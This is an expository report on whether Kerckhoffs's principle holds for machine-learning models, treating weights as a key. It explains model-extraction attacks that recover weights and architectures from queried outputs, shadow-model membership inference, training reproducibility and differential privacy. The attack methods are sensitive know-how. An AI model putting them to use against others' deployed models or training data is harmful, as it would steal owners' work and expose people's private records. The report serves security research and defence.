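# Kerckhoffs's Principle in Machine Learning: Model Weights as the Only Secret, and Whether Behaviour Reveals Them

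## Kerckhoffs's principle and the parts of a trained network

Kerckhoffs's principle is the rule in cryptography that a cipher should stay secure even when an opponent knows everything about it except the key. In machine learning, the corresponding opponent would know a neural network's structure and how its owner trained it, but not its weights, the numbers that training produced. Companies often keep the weights secret while letting anyone send the network inputs and read its outputs. This raises three questions, and answering one does not settle the others: whether the outputs determine the weights, whether anyone can compute the weights in practice if they do, and whether keeping the weights secret protects the training data.

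### The principle

Auguste Kerckhoffs, a Dutch linguist who taught German in Paris, listed six requirements for an army's cipher in *La cryptographie militaire*, a pair of articles from 1883. A few people who exchange letters for a short time can use almost any ingenious trick, but an army needs a system that serves all its commanders indefinitely. He therefore required that an army's system not depend on secrecy and that it could fall into enemy hands without inconvenience. By secrecy he meant keeping the tables, code dictionaries and mechanical devices secret, not the key. If many officers carry the same code dictionary, the enemy may capture a copy in any engagement, even without a traitor's help. He recalled that during Napoleon's war in Spain a Spaniard stole the French general Suchet's cipher and used it to help his countrymen retake Mequinenza and Lerida. Kerckhoffs thought the army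 should give up secret methods and adopt a method that its schools could teach openly and neighbouring countries could copy.

Something still has to stay secret, or the enemy could read the message as easily as the recipient. The key is a better candidate than the algorithm because it is small and replaceable. Rosulek (2019), in the textbook *The Joy of Cryptography*, argues that the owner of a leaked key can simply pick another, whereas replacing a leaked secret algorithm means inventing a new one. Many pairs of users can also share one algorithm, each pair with its own key. One of Kerckhoffs's own requirements was that correspondents be able to remember the key without notes and change it at will. Gantmann and Akhawe, in *(Re)-introducing La Cryptographie Militaire*, point out that people who cite the principle often forget this requirement. Petitcolas (2023), in *Kerckhoffs' Principle*,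 concludes that security systems of every kind should have few secrets and make them easy to replace.

Shannon gave the principle its mathematical form in *Communication Theory of Secrecy Systems* (1949). He treated a cipher as a family of reversible transformations, T₁, T₂ and so on, one for each possible key. He then assumed that "the enemy knows the system being used", meaning that the enemy knows every transformation and the probability of each key, but not which key the sender chose. Shannon had two replies to the objection that real codebreakers often know less. If an analyst is unsure which of three types of cipher is in use, one can count the choice of type as part of the key, and the theory still applies. The assumption is also "pessimistic and hence safe, but in the long run realistic", because a user must expect the enemy to discover the system eventually. On this view, secrecy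 comes entirely from the enemy's uncertainty about which key the sender chose, so a family with only one transformation provides no secrecy.

Shannon also distinguished two senses in which a cipher can be secure. The intercepted text may leave several possible solutions, or it may leave only one that takes too much work to find. For a simple substitution cipher on English text, about 30 letters are enough to leave essentially one solution. Two ciphers that become uniquely solvable after the same number of letters can still differ enormously in the work needed to solve them. Kerckhoffs had already required only that a cipher be indecipherable in practice, if not mathematically. Similarly, a network's outputs can determine its weights even if an attacker can't feasibly compute them.

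### What a trained network consists of

A neural network is a function with adjustable numbers in it. Consider a very small one, with two inputs x₁ and x₂, one hidden layer of two neurons, and one output:

h₁ = ReLU(2x₁ − x₂ + 1)

h₂ = ReLU(−x₁ + 3x₂ − 2)

f(x) = 3h₁ − h₂ + 0.5

Each hidden neuron multiplies the inputs by its own weights, adds a constant (its bias) and applies an activation function. The activation function here is the rectified linear unit, ReLU(z) = max(0, z), which keeps a positive number and turns a negative one into zero. For the input (1, 0), the upper neuron computes 3 and passes it on. The lower one computes −3, so it passes on zero, and the output is 9.5. For the input (1, 2), both neurons are on, with values 1 and 3, and the output is 0.5. The output follows one linear formula as long as no neuron switches on or off. The formula changes at a critical point, an input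 at which one neuron's ReLU receives exactly zero.

With any number of inputs and neurons, a network of this form computes f_θ(x) = A₂ ReLU(A₁x + b₁) + b₂, where the matrices A₁ and A₂ hold the multipliers, b₁ and b₂ hold the biases, and θ stands for all of these numbers together. The toy network has nine parameters. A network that classifies handwritten digits from 784 pixels through 128 hidden neurons has about 100,000. Deeper networks repeat the pattern, feeding each layer's results into the next.

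Five things go into such a network or come out of its making, and an attacker may know some of them and not others:

- The architecture is the fixed structure into which the numbers go: the types and sizes of the layers, the connections between them and the activation functions. In the toy network it is everything except the nine numbers.
- The training data are the examples from which the network learns, such as images paired with correct labels.
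- The training procedure is the algorithm that sets the numbers, along with its settings. Most procedures are versions of stochastic gradient descent. The computer draws a small random batch of examples, works out how the error on that batch would change with each number in θ, and moves every number a small step in the direction that reduces the error: θ_new = θ_old − η × (average gradient over the batch), where the learning rate η fixes the size of the step. It repeats this many times.
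- The random seed is the starting value for the random choices in training, chiefly the initial numbers in θ and the order of the batches.
- The weights, or parameters, are the numbers in θ when training ends, biases included.

The seed and the data have their own entries because someone who had both, along with the architecture and the training procedure, could rerun the training and obtain θ without querying the model, provided the machine's arithmetic repeats exactly. Keeping the weights secret therefore requires keeping at least one of these four secret too. Rosulek notes that, similarly, an attacker may have the source code of a randomised key generator and still not know which key it produced.

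Rerunning the same training on real hardware does not always produce the same network, and the results can differ substantially. In *High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks*, Jagielski, Carlini and colleagues (2019) trained copies of a target network on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small clothing images, and controlled the starting weights and the batch order separately. The copies gave the same label as the target on 93.7% of test images when both matched the target's and 93.4% when neither did, so knowing the target's starting weights and batch order barely helped on these images. On uniformly random inputs, agreement was 65.7% when both matched and 60.2% when neither did. Jagielski and colleagues attribute the remaining disagreement in the matched runs to nondeterminism in the graphics processors. That may not be the whole cause, since the copies learned from the target's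 answers rather than from the labels used to train the target.

### A cipher and a network side by side

*Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models* (Carlini, Jagielski and Mironov, 2020) argues for treating hidden weights like a cipher's key. A cipher E_k(x) uses a key k to turn a plaintext x into a ciphertext, and a network f_θ(x) uses weights θ to turn an input x into an output. In a chosen-plaintext attack, the attacker tries to work out k by choosing plaintexts and seeing how the cipher encrypts them, using each result to choose the next. Someone who tries to work out θ by sending chosen inputs to a network is doing much the same thing. The paper's definition of this attack also gives the attacker the architecture from the start, which applies Kerckhoffs's assumption to neural networks.

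They argued from this comparison that it would be very surprising if neural networks resisted chosen-plaintext attacks. Cryptographers needed decades to design ciphers that do, and resisting these attacks is a cipher's main purpose, whereas designers of neural networks aim for accuracy and do not consider the attacks at all. This is a good reason to look for attacks, but it does not prove that they exist. A function can be hard to reverse without anyone having intended it, and only attacking a given network can settle how hard it is to reverse.

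Deep networks also resemble block ciphers in structure. A block cipher, which encrypts text in chunks of fixed size, alternates small nonlinear substitutions with linear steps that mix the whole chunk. Carlini, Chávez-Saab and colleagues (2024), in *Polynomial Time Cryptanalytic Extraction of Deep Neural Networks in the Hard-Label Setting*, observe that deep networks have the same layering. In both, the nonlinear steps are public and the secret numbers are in the linear ones. But *Is the Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Really Polynomial?* (2025) cautions against treating the two as identical. In a block cipher, changing a single bit of the input greatly alters the nonlinear behaviour, which gives the cipher much of its strength. In a ReLU network, a small enough change usually switches no neuron, so an attacker can change the input gradually until one does.

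Carlini, Jagielski and Mironov name three differences between their problem and ordinary codebreaking, one of which is what counts as success. Cryptographers call a cipher broken if someone can distinguish its output from a random function's, even without learning any of the key. An attack on a network is interesting only if it reveals weights, because it doesn't matter whether a network looks random.

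Another difference is that a network discards information. Shannon's transformations are reversible because the recipient has to recover the message, whereas a network may take in an image of many thousands of numbers and return a single probability. A message authentication code, a short keyed tag that proves nobody has altered a message, is more like a network in this respect. But its designers try to prevent two messages from sharing a tag, while a useful classifier has to give many different pictures of a dog the same answer.

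They consider arithmetic the most important difference in practice. Ciphers compute with exact values from a finite set, while networks compute with rounded approximations to real numbers, so an attack that would be simple with infinite precision has to handle rounding errors. None of the three differences bears on whether weights also function as a key for their owner, which is a separate question from whether an attacker can search for them as one would search for a key.

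### What the attacker can see

An attacker with query access, also called black-box access, can only choose inputs and see outputs, as a customer of a paid prediction service does. An attacker with white-box access has the weights and can run the network privately, inspect every neuron and compute how the output responds to any change. Successful extraction turns query access into white-box access, because the attacker can study a close enough copy privately. Computers that run networks can also leak weights through timing, memory access and power use. Spielman, Oswald and colleagues (2025) demonstrated leakage through memory access in *Activation Functions Considered Harmful*, and *ML Models Are Not Ciphers* (2026) investigated leakage through power use. This report is about what the outputs reveal.

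Outputs come in different amounts of detail. A classifier first computes a raw score for each class, called a logit. It then usually converts the logits z₁, z₂, … into probabilities with the softmax formula, pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ). Suppose a network that knows three classes gives a picture the logits 2 for dog, 1 for car and −1 for ship. Jagielski and colleagues distinguish five levels at which its owner might answer a query:

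| Level of output | What the attacker sees for this picture |
|---|---|
| Hard label | dog |
| Label and its score | dog, 0.705 |
| Top-k scores (here k = 2) | dog, 0.705; car, 0.259 |
| All scores | dog, 0.705; car, 0.259; ship, 0.035 |
| Logits | dog, 2; car, 1; ship, −1 |

The full set of scores reveals almost as much as the logits, because taking the logarithm of each probability gives back the logits up to one constant added to all of them, provided the owner does not round the probabilities heavily. Hard labels reveal much less. With two classes, each query yields a single bit, and the attacker can see when the top class changes but not how the output changes gradually with the input. In the 2024 paper, Carlini and colleagues number the levels from S1 (hard label) to S5 (logits), from hardest to easiest for the attacker.

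### What the attacker wants

"Stealing a model" can mean several things, and a result about one may reveal little about the others. Jagielski and colleagues order the possible goals by how much of the target model the attacker must reproduce.

The most demanding goal is an exact copy, with the same architecture and the same value for every weight. For ReLU networks, no attacker can be sure of achieving this from outputs alone, because different weights can compute the same function. For instance, swapping the toy network's two hidden neurons rearranges θ without changing any output.

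An attacker using outputs alone can recover at most a functionally equivalent network, one whose output equals the target's on every allowed input: f_θ̂(x) = f_θ(x) for all x, where θ̂ denotes the attacker's weights. These inputs include ones that no ordinary user would send, such as random noise.

An attacker may settle for fidelity, which means agreement with the target on most inputs drawn from a chosen distribution, usually the kind of data the network was made for. Jagielski and colleagues measure it as the probability that the two networks pick the same label. In their clothing experiment, copies that matched the target on more than 93% of test images disagreed with it on over a third of random inputs, so a copy with high fidelity can still be far from equivalent.

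The least demanding goal is task accuracy, which means obtaining a network that performs the task well. This can conflict with fidelity, which requires a copy to reproduce the target's mistakes. If the target labels 90% of images correctly, a flawless classifier agrees with it on only 90% of them. Accuracy is enough for a thief who wants to avoid the cost of building a model. Fidelity is more useful to someone planning a further attack, such as finding inputs that fool the target or determining whether a particular record was in its training data.

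An attacker can also copy a model's accuracy with very few queries. In one of their experiments, the target had learned to read house numbers from 73,257 labelled photographs and was right on 97.36% of test images. The attacker had the same photographs without the labels, asked the target to label 250 of them, and trained a copy that was right on 95.82%. This is a serious loss for an owner who values the model for its ability to read house numbers. But it reveals next to nothing about θ, because the attacker never looked for the target's weights and found different ones that perform about as well.

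Computers round numbers, so even an attacker who aims at equivalence must allow for some error. Carlini and colleagues, in the 2020 paper, call two networks f and g (ε, δ)-functionally equivalent on a set of inputs if |f(x) − g(x)| ≤ ε for at least a fraction 1 − δ of that set, which means the error may exceed ε on at most a fraction δ of the inputs. Weight recovery, in the strict sense, means using outputs to compute a set of weights that is functionally equivalent to the hidden ones or very close to them, and the house-number copy would not qualify.

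## Why the design is assumed known, and whether weights work as a key

Researchers who try to recover a network's weights usually assume the attacker already knows its architecture, and some assume the attacker knows the training procedure too. Together these make up the network's design. Such assumptions predate attacks on deep networks. According to *Security Evaluation of Support Vector Machines in Adversarial Environments* (2014), which deals with an earlier kind of classifier, security studies often assume an attacker who knows at least the learning algorithm and which features of each input it uses. Privacy researchers sometimes assume the attacker knows even more. The attacker in *Reconstructing Training Data with Informed Adversaries* (2022) has the weights, the training algorithm and all but one of the training records.

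The argument for assuming a known design has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Designs are few, and attackers can look most of them up or discover them.
2. A secret that many people share will leak sooner or later.
3. A security guarantee that fails once the design is out is worth little.
4. Therefore only the weights should count as secret.

### Whether attackers can find out the design

Instead of inventing an architecture, many owners take a network that somebody else has trained on general data and continue training it on their own, which is called transfer learning or fine-tuning. The starting network usually has one of several standard architectures, so an attacker who doesn't know the exact one may need to try only a few, as *Securing Transfer-Learned Networks with Reverse Homomorphic Encryption* (2025) points out. Counting the choice of design as part of the key, as Shannon suggested,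 adds very little. A choice among eight equally likely designs adds log₂ 8 = 3 bits, whereas a typical cipher key has 128 or more.

The premise that attackers already know the design is false for the large commercial language models, which are some of the most valuable networks. Customers of closed models such as GPT, Claude and Gemini cannot know the architecture, as Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (2026) complain in *OPEN-1B*, although researchers have estimated some dimensions of such models from their outputs. But Shannon needed to assume only that the enemy would eventually learn the design, and an attacker with query access may be able to learn it unaided.

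### Reading an architecture from recovered weights

Liu, Ma and colleagues (2026) argue in *Extracting CNNs in the Unknown-Architecture and Feedback-Agnostic Setting* that assuming a known architecture is unrealistic, because real deployments don't disclose the architecture. They show that attacks on convolutional networks can work without this assumption.

A convolutional network processes images and similar data. Each convolutional layer slides a small square grid of weights, the kernel, across the image, moving it a fixed number of pixels (the stride) at a time and computing one response at each position. One can treat each position as a separate neuron that has a weight for every pixel of the image, with all weights outside its patch equal to zero, and can infer the architecture from these zeros.

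Existing attacks on such networks begin by searching for critical points. Near a critical point x, the attacker sends inputs x + δ and x − δ for various small changes δ and computes f(x + δ) + f(x − δ) − 2f(x). The result is zero wherever the output follows a single linear formula, so anything left over comes from the neuron that is switching on or off. Enough of these measurements form a system of linear equations, and its solution is a vector proportional to that neuron's weights, with one entry per pixel. Suppose the image has 7 × 7 pixels and the recovered vector, laid out as an image, looks like this:

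```
0   0   0   0   0   0   0
0   0   0   0   0   0   0
0   0   2  -1   4   0   0
0   0   6   3  -2   0   0
0   0   1   5  -3   0   0
0   0   0   0   0   0   0
0   0   0   0   0   0   0
```

The nonzero entries fill a 3 × 3 square, so the kernel is 3 × 3. Another critical point may give the same nine numbers, up to a common factor, in a square that starts two columns further to the right. Any two squares lie a whole number of strides apart, so once the attacker has found enough of them, the smallest distance between two squares is the stride, here 2. Other patterns give the rest of the architecture:

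| Pattern in the recovered vectors | What it reveals |
|---|---|
| No vector has a block of zeros | The layer is fully connected: every neuron sees the whole input |
| Squares near the edge of the image are cut off | The layer adds a border of zeros around the image |
| The squares contain several distinct sets of numbers | The layer has that many kernels |
| Some vectors contain two shifted squares | The layer uses max pooling, which keeps only the largest response in each small window |
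| Vectors from the next layer contain blocks of equal numbers | The layer uses average pooling, which averages the responses in each window |

The two shifted squares appear because max pooling adds another way for the output to bend. When two responses in a window tie for the largest, a small change determines which one passes on, and the recovered vector is the difference between two copies of the kernel. The width of the pooling window is the greatest distance between such copies divided by the stride, plus one. Neurons in deeper layers depend on many patches at once, so the vectors recovered from them have nonzero entries spread over a larger area. The attack filters these out by keeping only solid squares whose numbers recur in the same proportions.

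Liu and colleagues tested this on two small networks from earlier attacks, one of them a variant of LeNet-5. They recovered the architecture of every layer exactly, both from logits and from hard labels. For the smaller network, recovering the architecture and weights from logits took about 1.5 million queries and 159 seconds. The architecture took about 214,000 of those queries and 17 of those seconds, and the attacker needs the same queries to recover the weights anyway.

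These two networks have the same kernel size, stride, padding and pooling in every layer, so they are a weak test of a method for telling designs apart. The researchers therefore trained a network to read handwritten digits using three convolutional layers with kernel sizes of 3, 5 and 3, strides of 1, 1 and 2, and different pooling treatment in each layer. They recovered every setting from 700 critical points per layer, again with access to logits.

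The attacker in these experiments can send any numerical input to a network that computes in 64-bit arithmetic, and knows that every activation function is a ReLU. The method also assumes that convolutional layers come before fully connected ones and that padding and pooling follow one of a few standard patterns. So the attacker still starts with a known family of designs and works out which one the network uses. This supports the premise for small networks of a familiar kind, but provides little evidence about a large model with an unpublished type of layer.

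This attack also doesn't support the conclusion that the weights are the right thing to keep secret, because the attacker reads the architecture from vectors that are themselves pieces of the weights. Any attacker who recovers a network's architecture this way is close to recovering its weights too.

### Shared secrets and fragile guarantees

Kerckhoffs worried about secrets that many officers had to carry, and many people know a network's design. An engineer who changes jobs can remember how many layers the network has and how the team trained it, and can leak the design by describing it. Nobody can memorise a billion weights, so leaking them requires copying a file. That makes weights easier to guard, with access limits and logs for example, but Kerckhoffs's worry still applies to them because every machine that runs the network needs a copy.

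The case against fragile guarantees is strongest in research on adversarial examples, inputs that an attacker has altered slightly to make a network err. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) advise anyone proposing a defence to assume that the attacker knows how it works. A defence that withstands such an attacker also withstands one who knows less, but the reverse doesn't hold. They cite defences that scramble the network's gradients, which show how the output responds to small changes in the input. Standard attacks follow the gradients and therefore fail, but an attacker who knows about the defence can recover the same information by sending queries or measuring error differently. The network is then about as vulnerable as before.

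Their attacker knows the weights as well as the design, so this reasoning goes further than Kerckhoffs's. If one should assume the worst about what attackers know, it isn't obvious why one should assume they don't know the weights. But a guarantee has some value even if it lasts only until a secret gets out. An owner who replaces a spam filter every month may be content if attackers need two months to learn how it works. The worst-case assumption is right for systems that have to stay secure for years.

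The three premises are reasons not to rely on a secret design, but even if all of them are true, they don't show that an owner can rely on secret weights. That depends on whether weights do the job that a key does in a cipher.

### Hiding details as an extra layer

The UK's National Cyber Security Centre gives advice that seems to contradict Kerckhoffs. One of its *Machine learning principles* is to "minimise an adversary's knowledge". This advice was in the first edition, *Principles for the security of machine learning* (2022), and stayed in an update that the regulatory news service DataGuidance dates to 22 May 2024.

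The NCSC's reason is that attacks often begin with reconnaissance, and details about a model's performance, architecture and training data help an attacker prepare. If an owner announces which open model a service is based on, an attacker can download that model, develop an attack on it in private, and then try it on the service. The agency also advises owners to include no more detail in outputs than users need. If users whom the owner doesn't fully trust need to see numerical values, it suggests making the values less precise or supplying them more slowly. But it tells owners to weigh the risks of publishing against the benefits, and concedes that details of many models may already be public because the field grew out of academic research.

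*The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"* (2025) accepts that concealing how a well-protected system works may make it harder to attack, because the attacker has to work out the design first. It objects to relying on concealment as the main protection, which can give the owner a false sense of security.

An owner who fine-tunes an open model can keep its name secret while still assuming that attackers know it. The owner tests the service against attacks developed on the open model, fixes what can be fixed, and then leaves the name out of the marketing. If the name gets out, the owner loses only the time that attackers would have spent trying other candidates. An owner who skips the tests is exposed to those attacks as soon as somebody guesses the name. Kerckhoffs's principle is about what to assume when judging whether the service is secure, and the NCSC's is about what to publish afterwards,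 so an owner can follow both.

Concealment still keeps outsiders from examining a system and finding its flaws, though this matters less if few would have looked. *The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"* cites the security expert Bruce Schneier's caveat that open code is safer only if people study it and its developers fix bugs promptly.

### Weights compared with a cipher's key

Carlini, Athalye and colleagues allow a defence to keep a small amount of information secret, as a cipher does, if there is an efficient way to generate a new secret after a leak and an attacker who queries the system cannot extract any information about it. Random numbers drawn afresh for each query are acceptable, but a fixed random vector added to every output is not, because an attacker can recover it by subtracting the expected output from the one received. These conditions were written for secrets inside a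 defence, but they are a fair test of anything that is supposed to work like a key. A good key is also small, chosen at random by its owner, and unrelated to public information.

Replacing weights means training the model again, which takes far longer than the fraction of a second needed to replace a key. Donaghy and colleagues spent 29.5 days training OPEN-1B, a fairly small language model with 1.61 billion weights, on six machines with eight graphics processors each. It took that long mostly because they used a special training method that outsiders can check. At the speed they measured for ordinary software on the same machines, training on the same 400 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) would still have taken about four days, and the largest models need far more computation.

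Retraining a model after its weights are stolen protects the owner less than changing a stolen key would. After two correspondents change keys, a thief with the old key can still read their old messages but not their new ones. Stolen weights, however, still perform the task after the owner retrains. A network retrained on the same data may also share many of the old one's weaknesses, so attacks that the thief develops on the stolen copy may work on its replacement. The owner could change the weights instantly by swapping hidden neurons, but this would give no protection because the network's outputs would stay the same.

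Weights also do badly on the condition that use should not reveal the secret. Users of a good cipher can encrypt millions of messages under one key without revealing it, but as Carlini and colleagues noted in 2020, nobody builds networks to have this property. The simplest network, with no hidden layer, computes a weighted sum f(x) = w·x + b. An input of all zeros returns b, and an input with a single 1 in position i returns wᵢ + b, so an attacker needs 785 queries to recover all the weights for a 784-pixel image. Hidden layers make the task harder, but not impossible, as the convolutional networks show. Experiments are needed to determine how much harder it gets for large networks and less detailed outputs.

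All 2¹²⁸ possible values of a random 128-bit key are equally likely. Model weights also start as random numbers, but every training step moves them towards values that suit the data. Different weights can behave much like the right ones, whereas a guessed key is useless if even one bit is wrong. In the clothing experiment by Jagielski and colleagues, the copies agreed with their target on most test images even when they started from unrelated weights.

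Weights are much larger than a conventional key. A 128-bit key fits in 16 bytes, while OPEN-1B's 1.61 billion weights would fill about 1.6 gigabytes at one byte each. A thief needs longer to copy a large file and is more likely to be noticed, but a small secret is easier to guard and to change, which is why Kerckhoffs wanted a key that people could remember. The size of the file also doesn't measure how much an attacker would have to guess, because the weights all come from one training run on one set of data, so their values are far from independent.

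The last property, having no connection with public information, fails most clearly in transfer learning. The starting weights are often public, so only the later changes are secret. If the owner retrained only the final layer, an attacker who identifies the starting network already has all the other layers.

Weights are more like code dictionaries, which Kerckhoffs wanted armies to give up, than like keys. The dictionaries were also large and expensive to reissue, and every post needed a copy.

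### Retraining from the data, code and seed

An attacker who has the training data and the seed as well as the design can obtain the weights by rerunning the training. The attacker's run starts from the same weights as the owner's and draws the same batches, so it computes the same gradient at each step and ends with the same weights. In Shannon's terms, only one transformation is possible, so the weights are no longer secret.

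More generally, θ = T(A, P, D, s), where T is the training run, A the architecture, P the training procedure, D the data and s the seed. An attacker who knows A, P and D faces at most as many possible values of θ as there are seeds. With a 32-bit seed that is about 4.3 billion, or 32 bits of uncertainty, however many weights the network has. The attacker can check a guess by training with that seed and comparing the result with the target on a few inputs. The only obstacle is the amount of computation training requires. For a network like OPEN-1B, trying even 100 seeds with ordinary software would occupy the same six machines for more than a year.

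All this assumes that T gives the same result every time, but on real hardware it often doesn't. Computers round after each addition, so the order of a sum can affect its result. With three significant digits, (100 + 0.4) + 0.4 gives 100, because each small number disappears in the rounding, but 100 + (0.4 + 0.4) gives 101. Graphics processors split long sums into pieces and add the pieces in an order that can depend on the number of processors, the method the software uses and the timing of individual threads. Rhyner, Gao and colleagues (2026) found in *CertiSum* that repeating a training run on the same two processors gave identical results, but using four changed them.

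Tiny differences of this kind grow during training. *Reproducible by Seed?* (2026) cites a finding by Summers and Dinneen that changing a single bit of the starting weights leads to a vastly different final model. Donaghy and colleagues point out that the same seed produces three different sequences of random numbers on an ordinary processor, an NVIDIA graphics processor and an Apple one. In 2023, Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud could still reasonably write in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* that hardware noise keeps any two training runs from ending with exactly the same weights.

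Engineers have since shown how to remove this noise. Donaghy and colleagues fixed the order of every sum, made different processors round in the same way, and computed each random number directly from the seed and its position in the sequence. Anyone can now replay any training step of OPEN-1B on an ordinary computer and get the same bits, although the method made training five to seven times slower than with ordinary software. Rhyner and colleagues instead made the sums exact, so that their order no longer matters. In runs of 200 steps, an 8-billion-parameter model had identical weights on AMD and NVIDIA processors. On AMD processors, each step took 12% to 61% longer at the larger input sizes they tested. DeepSeek has also made the training software for its V4 model deterministic from end to end, according to *Taming Bitwise Behavior in GPU Kernels with Tensor Core* (2026).

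Repeatable training makes errors easier to find and lets an outsider check that a model came from the data its developer named. But it also removes whatever protection noise in training gave the weights. Donaghy and colleagues published the data, the code, the seed and a copy of the weights from every hundredth step. If they had withheld only the final weights, anyone could have computed them by running at most 100 more training steps from the last published copy.

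Training noise is a poor substitute for a key. Nobody chooses it at random or measures how much uncertainty it adds, and an attacker with the same hardware and software may be able to reproduce it. It also changes only the exact weights, so an attacker whose training run diverges from the owner's still gets a network trained on the same data in the same way, which is as good as the original for most purposes.

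Among the things that go into training, the seed comes closest to a real key. It is small, and the owner can choose it at random, independently of public information. The finished network runs without it, so the owner can destroy it after training, whereas people who use a cipher have to keep their key. If the seed was long enough and no copy survives, even an attacker with the data and the code can't reproduce the exact weights by rerunning deterministic training. But the attacker can use another seed to train a network that does the job about as well.

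## What privacy analysis lets the attacker know

In privacy research, only the study of black-box membership inference normally gives the attacker everything except the weights. Differential privacy researchers give the attacker the weights too, and usually all of the training data except one record. Both groups study what a trained network reveals about the people in its training data, so what they let the attacker know is directly relevant to whether secret weights protect that data.

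### Shadow models

Membership inference means deciding whether a given record was in a model's training data. The attacker already has the whole record and lacks only that fact, which can still be damaging. If a hospital trained a model on patients with a certain disease, anyone who learns that a neighbour's record was in the training data also learns the neighbour's diagnosis. Membership is usually less sensitive than this, as Suri, Zhang and Evans point out in *Do Parameters Reveal More than Loss for Membership Inference?* (2024). Researchers study membership inference mainly because it is an easy way to measure how much a model leaks.

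The attack works because networks tend to be more confident about records they were trained on than about new ones. Confidence alone is a poor test, because a network can also be very confident about an easy record that was never in its training data. The attacker therefore needs to know how confident a network of this kind usually is about records inside and outside its training data. One way to find out is to train similar networks, which is easier if the attacker knows the design.

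Shokri, Stronati and colleagues (2016) introduced this method in *Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models*. Their attacker can query the target model and see its scores for every class. The attacker also either knows the architecture and training algorithm or can use the commercial service that trained the target. The attack has five steps:

1. The attacker collects data that resemble the target's training data. These may be real records from the same population, or artificial ones that match known statistics. An attacker who has neither can start from random inputs and keep changing them until the target classifies them with high confidence.
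2. The attacker uses the target's architecture and training algorithm to train several imitations, called shadow models. Each one learns from part of the data, and the attacker sets another part aside.
3. The attacker queries each shadow model with the records it learned from and with an equal number that it didn't, and marks the resulting scores "in" or "out".
4. The attacker trains a classifier on these marked examples to tell "in" from "out", using the scores and the record's true label.
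5. The attacker sends the record in question to the target and gives the target's scores to the classifier.

The attacker never needs the target's weights. The attacker knows which records each shadow model was trained on, and relies on the target behaving similarly because it has the same design.

In one test by Shokri and colleagues, the target models sorted shoppers into 100 styles based on what each had bought. Each model was trained on 10,000 shoppers' records, and the attacker used 20 shadow models. Half of the records the attacker tested were members, so a guess would be right half the time. When the attacker called a record a member, it was right 94% of the time against a model from Google's training service and 74% against one from Amazon's (medians across the classes). The researchers didn't know which algorithms or architectures these companies used, but they could still use them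 by having the same services train the shadow models. Even when the shadow models were trained on entirely artificial shopping records, the attack was right 90% of the time against Google's model.

The attack works best on overfitted models, which do much better on their training data than on new data. Shokri and colleagues trained one network on small colour photographs from 100 classes, and it labelled only 20% of new photographs correctly. When the attacker claimed that a photograph was in the training data, the claim was right 97% of the time. Against a network for 10 classes that labelled 60% of new photographs correctly, such claims were right 71% of the time.

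Later attacks required less knowledge. *ML-Leaks* (2018) used a single shadow model, and then dropped the requirement that the attacker know the target's structure. A still simpler attack uses only the loss, the measure of error that training tries to reduce. For a classifier, this is usually minus the logarithm of the score for the correct label, so a picture of a dog that gets a score of 0.705 for "dog" has a loss of 0.35. The attacker calls a record a member if its loss is below a threshold. In *Privacy Risk in Machine Learning* (2017), a simple threshold attack came surprisingly close to the accuracy of attacks that use shadow models.

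Knowing the design is more valuable to an attacker who must avoid false alarms. According to *Assessing Per-Sample Membership Inference Vulnerability without Retraining* (2026), leading attacks such as LiRA and RMIA still train shadow models. The attacker uses them to estimate the loss to expect on each record if it was in the training data and if it wasn't. Suri and colleagues compared LiRA with a single loss threshold on shopping records. With false alarms on 1% of non-members, the threshold caught 0.97% of members, no better than chance, while LiRA, using 127 other models of the same design, caught 4.70%.

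### The attacker in differential privacy

Differential privacy is a guarantee about a training algorithm, not about one trained network. An algorithm M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for any two datasets D and D′ that differ in one record and any set S of possible results,

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ.

Here a result is a set of trained weights, and the probabilities come from the random choices in training. If ε is small, the algorithm is about equally likely to produce any given weights with or without the record. The second number, δ, allows for rare failures and should be much smaller than one divided by the number of records.

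The definition limits membership inference directly. Let S be all the weights that would lead an attacker to say "member". If the record was in the training data, the probability of landing in S is the attacker's true-positive rate (TPR), and if it wasn't, the probability is the false-positive rate (FPR). The inequality then becomes

TPR ≤ e^ε · FPR + δ.

With ε = 1 and δ = 10⁻⁵, an attacker who accepts a 1% false-positive rate can correctly identify at most 2.718 × 1% + 0.001%, or about 2.7%, of members. The guarantee weakens quickly as ε grows. With ε = 8, e^ε is about 3,000, so the same calculation gives a limit far above 100%, which doesn't constrain the attacker at that false-positive rate.

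The definition implicitly assumes a very well-informed attacker, because the inequality must hold for every pair of datasets, including a pair the attacker knows completely. Sablayrolles, Douze and colleagues (2019), in *White-box vs Black-box*, describe the usual attacker in differential privacy as one who has the weights and all the training records except the one in question. They also explain that, when δ is zero, seeing the weights can raise the attacker's probability that the record was in the training set by at most ε/4. An attacker who starts at 50% can therefore reach at most 75% when ε = 1.

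Nasr, Song and colleagues (2021), in *Adversary Instantiation*, use a sum to show how noise can hide a record from someone who knows all the others. Suppose each person contributes a number between −1 and 1 and somebody publishes the total. An attacker who knows every number but one can subtract them from the total to find the last. To prevent this, the publisher adds a random number from a bell curve with standard deviation √(2 ln(1.25/δ))/ε, which is about 4.8 for ε = 1 and δ = 10⁻⁵. After subtracting, the attacker has the missing number plus noise that is usually several times larger. With a million contributors, the noise hardly affects the total's usefulness.

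The most common way to train networks privately, differentially private stochastic gradient descent (DP-SGD), applies this idea at every training step. It makes two changes to the ordinary procedure:

θ_new = θ_old − η × (average of the clipped gradients + noise)

Clipping shortens any record's gradient that is longer than a fixed limit C. Without clipping, a sufficiently unusual record could move the weights too far for any fixed amount of noise to hide. The noise is again drawn from a bell curve, and its size is proportional to C. The algorithm also chooses the records for each batch at random, so the attacker can't be sure when a record was used.

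Each step leaks a little, and the analyst must add up the leakage over thousands of steps. Nasr and colleagues note in the 2021 paper that simply summing the steps gives an ε above 10,000 for an accurate network, which is too large to guarantee meaningful privacy. More careful proofs give an ε below 10 for the same algorithm.

These privacy proofs assume the attacker can watch the whole training run. *Tight Auditing of Differentially Private Machine Learning* (Nasr, Hayes and colleagues, 2023) describes an attacker who sees the weights and the noisy gradient at every step and can choose a gradient to insert. Only the noise and the random choice of batches are hidden from the attacker, who has to work out whether the inserted gradient was used.

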